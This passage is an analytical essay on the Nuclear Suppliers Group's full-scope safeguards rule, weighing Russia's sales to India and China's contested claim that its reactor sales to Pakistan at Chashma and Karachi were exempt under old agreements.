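Defenders of the system argue that members care about their reputations and other governments' goodwill, so informal pressure restrains them even without a formal finding. Russia's conduct between the two shipments gives this argument some support. Russia justified its sale by citing an exception in the guidelines and did not reject the rule. Alexander Rumyantsev, who replaced Adamov as minister in March 2001, soon acknowledged that the guidelines limited what Russia could sell to India. Russia was already building two reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, under a 1988 agreement that it regarded as exempt, although American officials disputed this. It wanted to build more there, but said in 2006 that it would wait until the restrictions were lifted.

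Russia also looked for ways around the guidelines. It proposed making India an associate member of the NSG, but other members reacted badly. In November 2003 it offered to moor floating nuclear power stations off the Indian coast, operate them with Russian crews and sell India only the electricity. If Russia had not cared about the guidelines, it would have sold India the reactors.

Russia seems to have held back on fuel as well. Anthony and colleagues cite a December 2004 report in *The Hindu* headlined "Russian fuel for Tarapur ruled out". A year later, Varadarajan (2005) wrote that a more welcoming statement by Putin departed from recent Russian statements, which had tended to stress that the guidelines made cooperation impossible. This is the best evidence in the Tarapur case that pressure worked, because Russia apparently declined to repeat a sale that it had made once and still considered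 lawful.

Other explanations are possible. The first 58 tonnes may have lasted several years, leaving little urgency until about 2005. Russia also wanted the group to open the Indian market to new reactors, which were worth far more than fuel for two old ones, and another quarrel over Tarapur could have spoiled its chances. In that case the consensus rule would still have put pressure on Russia, because a seller that needs the other members to agree to an exemption has a reason not to annoy them. They lose that leverage if the seller believes it needs no exemption.

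Direct pressure from a powerful government worked more clearly in the case of Russia and Iran. In January 1995 Russia's atomic energy ministry signed a protocol with Iran that included plans for a gas centrifuge plant to enrich uranium. President Clinton objected, and at their Moscow summit that May President Yeltsin agreed to drop the plant. Iran was in the NPT and under full-scope safeguards, so the sale would not have broken the condition at issue in the Tarapur dispute. The two presidents settled the matter directly, at a time when Russia wanted a lot from Washington.

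These cases don't show how often pressure works. Successes probably stay confidential, as they do under the no-undercut commitment, while a failure like Tarapur becomes public when the fuel arrives. But the sales that most need stopping are those the seller values highly, and in 2001 the objections of 32 governments did not stop even a fairly small one.

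## Judging China's claim that Chashma 3 and 4 were exempt

Like Russia at Tarapur, China defended a disputed sale by citing an exception in the guidelines. It sold Pakistan two power reactors, Chashma 3 and 4, for a site in Punjab where it had already supplied two. China said the new reactors were exempt from the full-scope safeguards condition because they came under an agreement with Pakistan that predated its NSG membership. The United States and several European governments disagreed. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, so the claim has never been ruled on.

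### What paragraph 4(c) exempts

The exemption is in paragraph 4(c) of Part 1, next to the safety exception that Russia used. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007) contains the wording in force when the dispute began. Governments that adopted the full-scope condition at Warsaw need not apply it to "agreements or contracts drawn up on or prior to April 3, 1992". For governments that joined later, the condition covers only "agreements (to be) drawn up after their date of adherence", so a new member can still fulfil supply agreements it made before joining.

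Exempt sales must still meet other conditions. Under paragraph 4(d), IAEA safeguards must apply to the supplied goods, and suppliers "undertake to strive for the earliest possible implementation" of the full-scope condition even under old agreements. Paragraph 10 also requires the supplier to be satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Most of the dispute is over the meaning of "agreements", which the guidelines do not define. For the 1992 members the text mentions agreements and contracts, but for newcomers it mentions only agreements. A lawyer for China could argue that the drafters distinguished agreements from contracts. On that view, what matters is when the governments made their agreement, and a contract that their nuclear companies sign years later is not a new agreement.

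But if contracts are not agreements, a newcomer could have no nuclear agreement with a country, have its state company sign a reactor contract there the year after it joins, and still not be bound by the full-scope condition on that sale. The drafters cannot have meant that, so "agreements" probably includes contracts.

The members had at least two chances to clarify the exemptions. *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, an article from the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, a New Delhi think tank, reports that a working group set up in 1993 agreed on a narrow definition of the "exceptional cases" in the safety exception but left "agreements or contracts" undefined. In March 2004, according to a State Department fact sheet on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one delegation blocked compromise language clarifying both exemptions. The fact sheet does not name the delegation, but it was not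 China, which had not yet joined. Russia was most likely the one, since it had relied on both exemptions for its sales to India. The members admitted China in May 2004 without changing the wording of either exemption.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1986 | China and Pakistan sign a nuclear cooperation agreement with no end date |
| 1991 | Chinese and Pakistani nuclear bodies sign the contract for Chashma 1 |
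| March 2003 | The two sides sign a memorandum on Chashma 2 |
| 26 January 2004 | China applies to join the NSG |
| 4 May 2004 | The two sides sign the agreement to build Chashma 2 |
| Late May 2004 | NSG members accept China at their Plenary in Göteborg |
| April 2005 | Pakistani officials announce an agreement for two more reactors |
| October 2008 | Pakistan's foreign minister announces Chinese help with two more reactors under a "recently signed" agreement |
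| 2009 | The two sides conclude a general agreement for Chashma 3 and 4 |
| 21 September 2010 | China confirms the sale and cites a deal made in 2003 |
| 8 March 2011 | The IAEA's board approves safeguards for Chashma 3 and 4 |
| 2016 and 2017 | Chashma 3 and then Chashma 4 begin supplying the grid |

The 1986 agreement allows reactor sales but does not promise any. As IDSA quotes it, cooperation "may include" the design, construction and operation of power reactors, and either side may supply the material and equipment. China committed to a particular reactor in 1989. According to a summary of a British diplomatic file in Nonpro Archive's *Page 292 from FCO 177-540* (2023), technical difficulties and international pressure then delayed the deal. The Washington Times (2010) dates the contract for Chashma 1 to 1991, before the NSG adopted its full-scope condition and before China joined the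 group.

Chashma 2 was a much closer call, because the deal was signed only about three to five weeks before China joined the NSG, depending on which date is used. *Pact Signed for Second Nuke Plant* (Malik, 2004) reported the signing the day after it happened. The Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, says the NSG approved China's membership on 28 May and that it took effect on 10 June. Other accounts give 27 May for the approval.

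Paragraph 4(c) counts from the "date of adherence", and China had already written to the IAEA about the guidelines on 26 January. If that letter had been China's adherence, the deal of 4 May would, on a strict reading, have come too late to be exempt. But Wolf (2004), the American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, told Congress in his written testimony, *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, that China had promised to follow the guidelines "once admitted into NSG". IDSA points out that other newcomers adhered first and applied afterwards. By applying first, China gave itself four more months in which to sign.

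The dates for Chashma 3 and 4 are less certain because neither government has published the contracts. IDSA cites an April 2005 *Financial Times* report that China had agreed to provide two more 300-megawatt units within ten years. VOA reported the foreign minister's announcement in 2008, and Patil (2015), another Indian analyst, puts the general agreement in 2009. All of these dates fall after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. All four reactors at Chashma were operating by 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*.

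### The agreement of 2003

China's defence depends on a document from the year before it joined the group. On 21 September 2010 Beijing said that the sale was based on a contract made in 2003, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010). The German government later described the same document as a "bilateral agreement". A 2003 contract that named the two reactors would satisfy almost any reading of paragraph 4(c), but a general agreement to cooperate would satisfy only the most generous reading.

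On 24 March 2003, the China National Nuclear Corporation and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission signed a memorandum of understanding in Beijing with both prime ministers present. Business Recorder's *China signs deal to build Chashma-II nuclear power plant* describes it as a memorandum for Chashma 2. Dawn's *China to help set up nuclear power plant*, a report from the time, also mentions only one plant. In November 2003, the two countries' presidents resolved to enhance technical cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, which is too vague to count as a reactor sale.

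China may have meant another document that neither it nor Pakistan has published. Paragraph 4(c) uses "drawn up" rather than "signed", so even an agreed draft might qualify. Keeping such a text secret would not be surprising, since the two countries have released little about any of their nuclear dealings.

But later events make this hard to believe. If China had committed itself to both reactors in 2003, Pakistani officials had no obvious reason to announce a new agreement for two reactors in 2005, or to say in 2008 that two reactors came under a recently signed agreement. A leaked American cable from 2006 is stronger evidence against the claim. In it, according to Joshi, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Chinese foreign ministry official called reports of an agreement to supply two reactors baseless and said that China would abide by its obligations as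 an NSG member. Although diplomats sometimes deny things that are true, an official who believed that an exempt agreement already existed could simply have said so.

Pakistan's atomic energy commission also seems to have regarded the project as a challenge to the rules. A planning document for Chashma 3 and 4, quoted by IDSA, predicted that the project would "help to unshackle" Pakistan from the NSG's embargo and prompt other suppliers to follow. That sounds more like an attempt to set a precedent than to complete an earlier deal, although a planner could have hoped to do both.

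### What China told the group in 2004

On 18 May 2004, two weeks after China signed the Chashma 2 deal, the House Committee on International Relations questioned John Wolf about American support for China's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (*Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, 2004). Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that China might later defend more sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted China to set out the exact scope of the Pakistani contract in writing before it joined.

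Wolf replied that Chashma 2 would be exempt. His department had asked China to tell it promptly about any foreign nuclear projects it wanted to exempt, but he knew of no answer. He had not seen the Chashma 2 contract. "I am not aware that we have asked for the contract," he told Gary Ackerman, another Democrat, who thought any first-year law student would have asked for it. Wolf suggested that the terms might be commercially sensitive. He also told the committee that it overestimated America's ability to stop the sale. That was fair, but Ackerman was asking about US consent to China's membership, which the United States did control.

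When China joined the group, it made a formal "declaration of existing projects", according to Fred McGoldrick, a former State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Germany Opposes United States on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal*. He says the declaration cited a 1991 cooperation agreement with Pakistan. It covered Chashma 1 and a second reactor that China had just agreed to supply, and China argued that neither was a new commitment. McGoldrick considered even this claim dubious.

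Some participants remember a firmer statement. Hibbs reports, citing people who were present, that China listed the goods it was still committed to export and said it had no intention of selling Pakistan any reactors beyond the first two. Horner, in *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead*, refers to "several accounts" in which the group agreed that the second reactor was exempt and later ones were not. Joshi states as fact that China told members it would supply no more reactors, but his footnote leads back to Hibbs, so this isn't a separate source.

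The declaration seems never to have been published. The IAEA published China's letter of January 2004, but as IDSA and Wolf quote it, the letter only promises compliance after admission. The accounts of what China said in May warrant caution because they come from former officials and unnamed participants, who mostly spoke several years later, when they were already arguing about Chashma 3 and 4. But the accounts agree with each other, and Wolf's testimony shows that American officials had asked for exactly this kind of list before China joined.

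In 2004 China is said to have named only two reactors as existing projects and promised not to sell more. China could deny that it promised anything, since a government that says it has "no intention" of doing something can still change its mind. The list is harder to explain away, because if China had committed in 2003 to building Chashma 3 and 4, it left two power reactors off a declaration of existing projects that it made a few months later.

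Under paragraph 4(c), a project could be exempt whether or not China mentioned it, because the guidelines did not require a complete list. Wolf himself testified that they did not yet require China to report even on Chashma 2. China's defenders can therefore argue that Chashma 3 and 4 were exempt, but in doing so they concede that China misled the members about what they were accepting.

### Whether an old framework can cover a new reactor

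If the 2003 document did not cover Chashma 3 and 4, China would have to rely on its older cooperation agreement. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* reports that both governments presented the sale as a continuation of a nuclear accord from the 1980s. Whether that accord exempts the two reactors depends on what counts as the agreement for a reactor.

| What "agreement" means in paragraph 4(c) | Chashma 1 and 2 | Chashma 3 and 4 |
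|---|---|---|
| The contract for the particular reactor | Exempt | Exempt only if the two sides signed a contract for them in 2003, as China said in 2010 without publishing one |
| Any document that commits the supplier to the particular reactor | Exempt | Exempt only if the 2003 document contains such a commitment |
| A general cooperation agreement between the two governments | Exempt | Exempt, along with every reactor China sells Pakistan later |

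Perhaps surprisingly, IDSA, an Indian institute, gives the best argument for the broadest reading. The 1986 agreement covers reactor construction and never expires, and the guidelines set no standard for how specific an agreement must be. Members also knew that China cared about the full-scope condition. In 1996 it told the group's chair that it would not accept the condition at all, and in 2001 its ambassador, Sha, said the condition could affect "existing and potential future" cooperation with Pakistan. The next year the chair explained the exemption to Chinese officials and told them that members held "differing views" on how it applied in particular instances.

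IDSA infers from this history that China is very unlikely to have promised before joining that it would end its nuclear trade with Pakistan. A lawyer might add that governments have little ground to object if they leave a term vague, admit a country that has repeatedly asked about it, and then see that country choose the meaning that suits it.

But Sha's remark can also be used as evidence against China's claim. He would have had little reason to worry about future cooperation with Pakistan if the 1986 agreement had already exempted it. China apparently understood in 2001 that joining would limit what it could sell, and by January 2004 it had decided to join anyway. It may have found a reading of the exemption that removed the worry, as IDSA thinks, or it may have accepted the limit.

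Both sides can also find support in the IAEA's safeguards agreements. The one for Chashma 1, *INFCIRC/418* (1993), records that China agreed to supply the reactor "pursuant to an arrangement under" its cooperation agreement with Pakistan. *INFCIRC/920* (2017) uses the same formula for two later reactors at Karachi. China can point out that every sale has its legal origin in one continuing agreement. Its critics can answer that the promise to supply a given reactor is in the separate arrangement, and that each new arrangement is an agreement in its own right.

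The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because of the exemption's purpose. The guidelines are not a treaty, but a lawyer would probably interpret them like one, by the ordinary meaning of the words together with their context and purpose. British officials at Warsaw had referred to existing contracts. Wolf, who chaired the NSG in the spring of 2002, used the same phrase and also mentioned "the completion of agreements and contracts". They were describing a way to finish old deals. A framework agreement with no end date can never be finished, so an exemption for everything under it would last as long as China and Pakistan wanted.

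Paragraph 4(d) also counts against China's claim. It requires suppliers to strive for the earliest possible application of the full-scope condition, and a supplier can hardly be doing that while agreeing to supply two more reactors without it.

China's own actions in May 2004 also count against the broad reading. If the 1986 agreement exempted every later reactor, China had no need to sign the Chashma 2 deal before it joined the NSG, or to declare the project afterwards. The timing might be a coincidence, since the two sides had been working on the deal for more than a year. But together with China's questions about the exemption in 2002 and 2003, it looks as though China expected the date of each deal to matter.

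China also cited the IAEA's oversight of the reactors and the exemption that the group gave India in 2008. Neither is strong evidence that the sale was exempt under paragraph 4(c). Paragraph 4(d) requires safeguards on the reactors themselves in an exempt sale, so having them doesn't show that a sale is exempt. The IAEA's board considered only whether to apply safeguards, not whether the sale followed the group's guidelines. India's exemption names only India, so it doesn't cover sales to Pakistan.

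The Indian comparison is much stronger as a complaint about fairness, because India and Pakistan had both built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. But India's supporters asked the other members for an exemption and spent weeks winning over the last objectors. China could have asked for an exemption for Pakistan but did not, no doubt because several members would have refused.

Even if Chashma 3 and 4 had been exempt, paragraph 10 would still have required China to be satisfied that they would not help Pakistan's weapons programme. That requirement was a weaker ground for objecting. Joshi cites Indian analysts who thought the reactors would add little to Pakistan's arsenal, because they are under safeguards and Pakistan's bomb material comes from the enrichment plant at Kahuta and the reactors at Khushab. Wolf worried about what Chinese and Pakistani scientists might tell each other while working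 on Chashma 2.

### Russia's reactors at Kudankulam

Russia had already used the same exemption for the two Kudankulam reactors in India, which the Soviet Union had agreed to build in 1988. When Chinese officials asked the NSG's chair about the exemption in 2002, they also asked how it might apply to nuclear cooperation with India. They were presumably thinking of Kudankulam, where construction was just beginning.

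China's claim resembles Russia's claim about Kudankulam. Both suppliers relied on an agreement between governments made years before construction began, and the United States disputed both claims. India and Russia had also renegotiated their terms in 1998, so a strict critic could have called Kudankulam a new deal, as China's critics later did with Chashma 3 and 4. The other members never forced Russia to stop. China could reasonably have concluded that an old agreement was enough for an exemption.

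Kudankulam differs from Chashma because the 1988 agreement was for two reactors, and Russia built two. When Russia wanted to build more on the same site, it did not claim that the old agreement covered them. It signed for the next pair only after the group exempted India in 2008. If a framework agreement or an existing site were enough, Russia could have gone ahead years earlier, and it had a strong commercial reason to do so.

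Russia's restraint doesn't bind China. Russia also expected the group to make an exception for India and didn't want to jeopardize that, while China had no such prospect for Pakistan. But Russia's case is the closest thing to a precedent in the group's history, and Russia treated the exemption as covering only the reactors it had already promised. On that understanding, Chashma 1 and 2 correspond to the first two units at Kudankulam, and Chashma 3 and 4 to the ones Russia held back.

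### The objections of 2010 and 2011

In March 2010, Hibbs found what looked like official confirmation of the new sale on a display panel at an industry exhibition in Beijing. A subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation had listed two new reactors at Chashma among its projects up to 2015. Until then there had been only rumours and unconfirmed claims from Pakistani officials.

At the Plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, that June, Chinese officials answered questions from the United States and others with their vague assurance about following the guidelines. According to Hibbs, many of those present took this to mean that China regarded the new reactors as exempt. The vagueness avoided an argument because it gave the other governments no definite claim to reject. China made the claim openly three months later, outside the NSG.

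By the following spring the dispute had reached the IAEA, which needed to approve safeguards for the new reactors. Joshi reports that no member of its board objected. The United States supported the agreement even though it opposed the sale. A State Department official told Horner that safeguards gave greater assurance against diversion, and that the NSG was the right place to raise concerns about the transfer. Ten days after the vote, Assistant Secretary of State Robert Blake said in Beijing that Chashma 3 and 4 would be "inconsistent" with the commitments China made when it joined the NSG. Washington had asked China to present the scope and details of its plans for Pakistan to the group, but China had not done so.

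The American position is understandable, since reactors with inspectors are safer than reactors without them, but the United States gave up some leverage by taking it. The IAEA's board can decide by majority vote, so China could not have blocked a decision there on its own, although it could in the NSG. If the board had refused safeguards, China could not have supplied the reactors without breaking both paragraph 4(d) and the NPT. But refusing safeguards to enforce another body's rules would have damaged the IAEA, and some board members that had no quarrel with Pakistan would surely have voted against refusal.

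The members met again at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, on 23 and 24 June 2011. According to diplomats cited in Dawn, the United States and European countries expressed concern and asked for more information, and China replied that the reactors came under the agreement exempted in 2004. One diplomat summarised China's attitude as "that is as far as they feel they need to go". The meeting's closing public statement did not mention Chashma.

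The objectors were not united either. Members of the German parliament had asked their government whether it shared China's view. It replied on 9 June 2011, two weeks before Noordwijk, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Maßnahmen zur Stärkung der Non-Proliferation und nuklearen Exportkontrolle* (2011). In IDSA's translation, Germany relied on China's statement that the 2003 agreement covered the export, and concluded that China was not violating the guidelines. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011) pointed out that if Germany was right, China had grossly misinformed the United States as early as 2004.

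Germany's answer is weaker evidence than it seems. In IDSA's translation, the government repeats what China had said and gives no sign of having seen the agreement. It may have wanted to avoid a quarrel it could not win. But after this answer, the objectors could not claim that everyone except China read the guidelines their way.

Some diplomats were by then asking what they could get in return. One told the reporters that the two reactors might be "a price worth paying" if China said they were the last it would exempt. Horner heard similar ideas, including a more explicit promise from China than its 2004 one, and commitments like those India had made. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, suggested pressing for high standards of safety and physical protection. China made no public promise to stop at four reactors.

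The United States kept up its objection. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2013) that members had discussed the matter at the last several Plenaries, and that new reactors at Chashma appeared to go beyond what the group had exempted when it approved China's membership. The official used the cautious word "appears" even though the United States had taken part in the 2004 meeting.

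### Why Washington did not press harder

American officials repeatedly objected to the deal, and Blake argued that the United States could help with Pakistan's energy shortage in non-nuclear ways. So Joshi isn't quite right that Pakistan's need for electricity kept the United States from opposing the deal. But the officials did not attach any public penalty to the sale, and Joshi's other explanations for this are more convincing.

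The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. It also needed China's support for tougher sanctions on Iran. China could have vetoed the round that the UN Security Council adopted in June 2010, the month of the Christchurch meeting. Two reactors under inspection, which would do little for Pakistan's arsenal, must have seemed minor compared with either need. Some analysts in Washington disagreed and urged strong pressure, arguing that letting the sale pass would not necessarily win China's help on Iran or North Korea.

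The United States had also weakened its own argument in 2008, when it persuaded the group to waive the full-scope condition for India, its partner. Chinese officials cited that deal when they defended theirs. Supporters of the rule could reply that Washington had followed the procedure and China had not, but this was hard to argue in public because the United States had just had the rule suspended for a friend. From late 2010 President Obama also wanted India to join the NSG, which required China's consent.

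The timing only partly supports the view that the sale was China's answer to the Indian deal. The first reports of two more reactors came out in April 2005, three months before the American and Indian leaders announced their plans. Joshi thinks China and Pakistan had made preparations well before that and then waited to see whether India would get its exemption. This would explain both the denial in 2006 and the announcement in October 2008, a month after the members approved the exemption.

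Washington had the most influence over China in May 2004, when China's membership was still pending. Wolf believed that making membership conditional on other issues at the last moment would have ended China's cooperation on nuclear matters. A written list of exempt projects, attached to the admission decision and open to publication, would have been a smaller demand. The members may have thought that China's declaration served the same purpose, but they kept it confidential and so could not quote it when China changed its account six years later.

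### How far the record decides the question

On the published evidence, Chashma 3 and 4 were probably not exempt. The only 2003 document whose subject is publicly known concerns Chashma 2. The 1986 agreement could cover the new reactors only if it were read so broadly that the full-scope condition would have almost no effect on China's trade with Pakistan. Russia did not rely on that reading in the most similar case, and China's conduct in 2004 suggests that China did not either.

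The evidence shows only that China's claim was probably wrong. If the 2003 agreement committed China to two further reactors at Chashma, the sale would satisfy paragraph 4(c) even on a fairly strict reading, but China's 2004 declaration would then have left out half of its reactor commitments at the site. The declaration could also contain a general phrase about continuing cooperation that the participants have forgotten or did not think important.

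China claims the exemption, and only China and Pakistan certainly have the 2003 text. In court, a judge would normally expect China to produce the text and would draw an unfavourable conclusion if it refused. The guidelines put no such burden on a supplier, so China could assert the exemption, decline to give details and build the reactors. Patil notes that the group never reached consensus on whether the claim was valid. Consensus would have required China's own agreement, so it is hard to see how the group could have reached it.

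## Reactor sales to Pakistan after Chashma 4 and their effect on the rules

China then sold Pakistan three more power reactors, each more than three times as large as the earlier ones. Karachi 2 and 3 are on the coast, about 1,000 kilometres from Chashma, and joined the grid in 2021 and 2022. Chashma 5 is under construction beside the four older units. Neither government has published an agreement from before May 2004 covering any of the three, and Chinese officials gradually stopped referring to one.

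### Three large reactors

Most of the terms below come from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* (2025), a survey by the industry's trade body. The Chashma 5 budget comes from World Nuclear News' *Pakistan formalises Chashma 5 approval*.

| | Karachi 2 and 3 | Chashma 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Hualong One | Hualong One |
| Capacity | About 1,100 megawatts each | 1,200 megawatts |
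| Contract | August 2013 | Cooperation agreement in November 2017, final terms in June 2023 |
| Price | $9.1 to $9.6 billion for the pair | $4.8 billion as announced, $3.7 billion as budgeted |
| Chinese financing | $6.5 billion by one official figure, 82 per cent by another | 85 per cent of the announced price, 78 per cent of the budget |
| Construction began | August 2015 and May 2016 | December 2024 |
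| IAEA board approved safeguards | 8 March 2017 | 4 March 2026 |
| Status in November 2026 | In commercial operation | Containment dome in place |

The contract date for Karachi is less certain than it appears. In September 2013, Pakistan's atomic energy commission told Hibbs that the deal was "still pending" (*Pakistan's Next Chinese Reactor*, 2013) while the two sides negotiated the price. The Pakistanis wanted a discount for the risk because no reactor of the new type was running anywhere, and one proposal would have let Chinese companies own and operate the plant. Presumably the companies had signed their contracts before the financial terms were settled.

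Press reports in early 2013 also placed the new reactor at Chashma, and it became clear only later that it would go to Karachi. Chashma 5 then got its own agreement in 2017. A document from 2003 seems unlikely to have committed China to reactors whose site the two sides were still choosing ten years later.

The IAEA's board approved safeguards for Chashma 3 and 4 before construction started. It voted on safeguards for each later reactor at least nine months after construction had begun, so a refusal would have left Pakistan with a partly built plant. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif attended a ceremony for the dome of Chashma 5, which should produce power from September 2030, according to Gulf News' *Pakistan’s new nuclear plant takes shape ahead of time*.

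### How China defended the sales

In 2004 the other members accepted the second reactor at Chashma as exempt. It was a near copy of the first, with a capacity of about 325 megawatts. Chashma 5 is at the same site but has a different design, and Karachi 2 and 3 differ in both site and design.

When China joined the group, it disclosed its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan. A Carnegie Endowment commentary quotes what Condoleezza Rice told the Senate about it as secretary of state. The cooperation covered fuel and lifetime support for Chashma 1 and 2, fuel and safety services for two research reactors, and heavy water and safety services for the existing Karachi plant, a small Canadian reactor dating from 1971. Since China listed heavy water for an old reactor, it would surely have listed two new reactors if it had already promised them.

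Large Chinese reactors at Karachi were not a new idea in 2013, as a defender of China could point out, but the plans for them did not predate China's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They go back to Pakistan's energy strategy of 2005, a year after China joined. Pakistan tentatively planned two reactors, then dropped them when China postponed its only exportable design of that size in 2007.

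Chinese officials mostly avoided these details. In March 2013, after a report of a secret deal, a foreign ministry spokesman named Hong said that cooperation with Pakistan "does not violate relevant norms of the NSG" and was under IAEA safeguards, according to Firstpost. That December, The Hindu reported that his colleague Hua Chunying had defended the Karachi project as peaceful, consistent with both countries' obligations and a way to relieve power shortages. The newspaper added that some analysts in Beijing privately admitted the case for Karachi was far harder to make than the one for Chashma 3 and 4.

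At the end of 2013, China was still making the older argument. Hibbs (2013) reported in *China Provides Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan* that it traced its exports to a bilateral agreement from before 2004, which implied that they were exempt. But when the Arms Control Association gave China an "F" for its nuclear export controls in 2016, Hua's response, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*, cited peaceful purposes, IAEA supervision and "the NSG's principles" but not a contract from 2003.

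Officials no longer mentioned the rules when they presented Chashma 5 at its groundbreaking in July 2023. VOA's *China Begins Construction of Pakistan's Largest Nuclear Power Plant* reports that Yu Jianfeng, chairman of the China National Nuclear Corporation, called the project a milestone for the reactor's "global journey". He was promoting the reactor as an export, and Pakistan was its first foreign customer.

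As with Chashma 3 and 4, IAEA inspection of the Karachi reactors does not exempt their sale from NSG rules. The sale would be exempt under the broad reading of the 1986 cooperation agreement. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, still defends that reading and adds that the agreement does not specify a number of reactors.

China may have stopped giving reasons for its reactor sales because it no longer needed to. Its claim for Chashma 3 and 4 had prompted questions about the 2003 document, and it built the reactors without answering them. A more specific claim about the Karachi reactors would only have given critics something to check.

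### Whether the reactors help Pakistan make bombs

Any uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium, and Pakistan knows how to extract it. The World Nuclear Association reports that Pakistan appears to be rebuilding a reprocessing plant, which France began and abandoned in the 1970s, a couple of kilometres from the Chashma reactors. The simplest worry is that Pakistan could use this plant to extract plutonium for bombs from the reactors' spent fuel.

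The safeguards make that difficult to do in secret. The IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government* (2017), which covers Karachi 2 and 3, bars Pakistan from using the reactors, their fuel or any material produced in them for weapons. The ban extends to later generations of material, such as plutonium bred from plutonium. Pakistan can move the spent fuel to another plant on its territory only after the IAEA has arranged to inspect that plant. Pakistan cannot end the agreement alone. It lasts until safeguards have ended on every item it covers, unless both parties agree to end it sooner.

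Pakistan also has little need to divert material from its inspected reactors, because it has four uninspected reactors at Khushab dedicated to making plutonium for weapons. The IAEA's report for 2025 found that inspected material in India and Pakistan had stayed in peaceful use, according to the Egyptian site Sada El-Balad's *صناعة المتفجرات.. الطاقة الذرية تكشف مفاجأة بشأن المنشآت النووية في الهند وباكستان*, but that finding doesn't cover Khushab.

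A subtler worry is that imported fuel could let Pakistan send more of its own uranium to the Khushab reactors. Pakistan mines very little uranium (45 tonnes in 2015), and Khushab needs a share of it. The power reactors would then be helping the weapons programme even under perfect inspection. Critics of the 2008 exemption made this argument about India, and Pakistan still does.

The argument that imported fuel frees domestic uranium for other uses fits India much better than Pakistan. India already had power reactors running on its own scarce uranium, so imports could replace it. Pakistan's Chinese reactors have used Chinese fuel from the start. If China had refused to sell them, Pakistan would have burned more gas, coal or oil and still mined the same 45 tonnes of uranium. It could not have fuelled a large programme itself anyway. The government once set a target of 300 tonnes a year to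 meet a third of its expected needs, which implies a total of about 900 tonnes. Output in 2015 was 5 per cent of that total.

The old Canadian reactor at Karachi may be a partial exception. It ran on natural uranium, and a reactor of its size needs roughly 10 to 20 tonnes a year at full power. If Pakistan supplied that uranium from its own mines, the reactor's closure in August 2021, five months after Karachi 2 joined the grid, freed a significant amount compared with 45 tonnes. But the reactor was 50 years old and had run at reduced power for years, so it would probably have closed soon even without China's sales.

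It is harder to assess whether staff and equipment move from Pakistan's civil nuclear program to its weapons program. Pakistan's atomic energy commission runs the power stations and also an uninspected laboratory that extracts plutonium for weapons. The head of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the country's nuclear arsenal, attended the first concrete pouring at Chashma 5, according to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*. Engineers can move between the two programs, and a buyer can order ten pumps for a power station that needs eight and divert the other two. IDSA's *NSG Plenary Meeting* describes the civil projects as a façade for supplying Khushab, but it offers no evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), however, American official sources indicate that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement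 in transferring nuclear and missile items, although companies in China continue to export them, particularly to Iran and North Korea.

Warhead estimates don't settle the matter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) puts the stockpile at about 170, the same as in 2023. A Swedish institute's 2026 yearbook gives the same number, according to Business Today's *India expands nuclear edge over Pakistan; China races ahead in warhead buildup* (2026). Both Karachi reactors were running throughout that period. But the estimates are rough, and Pakistan kept accumulating fissile material that it could later turn into warheads.

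The reactors have probably added little to Pakistan's arsenal. The sales may have done more harm by weakening the group's bargaining power. India had to promise to separate its civil and military plants, among other things, before the group would open trade. Pakistan got its reactors without any comparable public promise, and the Institute for Science and International Security said in 2018 that it had "barely separated" the two. Pakistan would almost certainly not have given up its weapons for power stations, but it might have accepted terms like India's if China had not already been selling it reactors without them.

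### Whether other suppliers followed China

Planners at Pakistan's atomic energy commission had hoped that Chashma 3 and 4 would encourage other countries to sell to Pakistan, but none did. The World Nuclear Association describes China as the only country to defy the restrictions. Pakistan still cannot buy uranium on the open market, so the China National Nuclear Corporation has agreed to supply the Karachi reactors with fuel for their whole lives, which it puts at 60 years.

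The rule suits China quite well, because China considers itself exempt and everyone else's compliance removes its competitors. Hibbs imagined Chinese negotiators telling the Pakistanis that if they wanted more nuclear energy, "we are the only option you have". China may therefore have less interest in winning Pakistan a general exemption than its diplomatic support for Pakistan suggests.

The fuel contract also extends the dispute by decades. Each reload is a Trigger List export, so if the 60 years run in full, China will be relying on the exemption for old agreements into the 2080s. A future Chinese government that accepted the critics' view would still have to decide whether to stop fuelling operating power stations, and it could invoke the safety exception that Russia used at Tarapur to continue supplying them.

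There is little evidence that China's example has led to looser conduct elsewhere. In the clearest recent case, the Trump administration signed a nuclear agreement in July 2026 that could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium to 20 per cent without an additional protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026). The United States had led the effort to tighten the group's rules on enrichment in 2011, and the association thinks the deal undermines them, but it doesn't connect the deal to Pakistan. Saudi Arabia, unlike Pakistan, is in the NPT, the deal concerns a different paragraph of the guidelines, and Washington had its own reasons for signing. The agreement does make it more awkward for American officials to criticise China over commitments.

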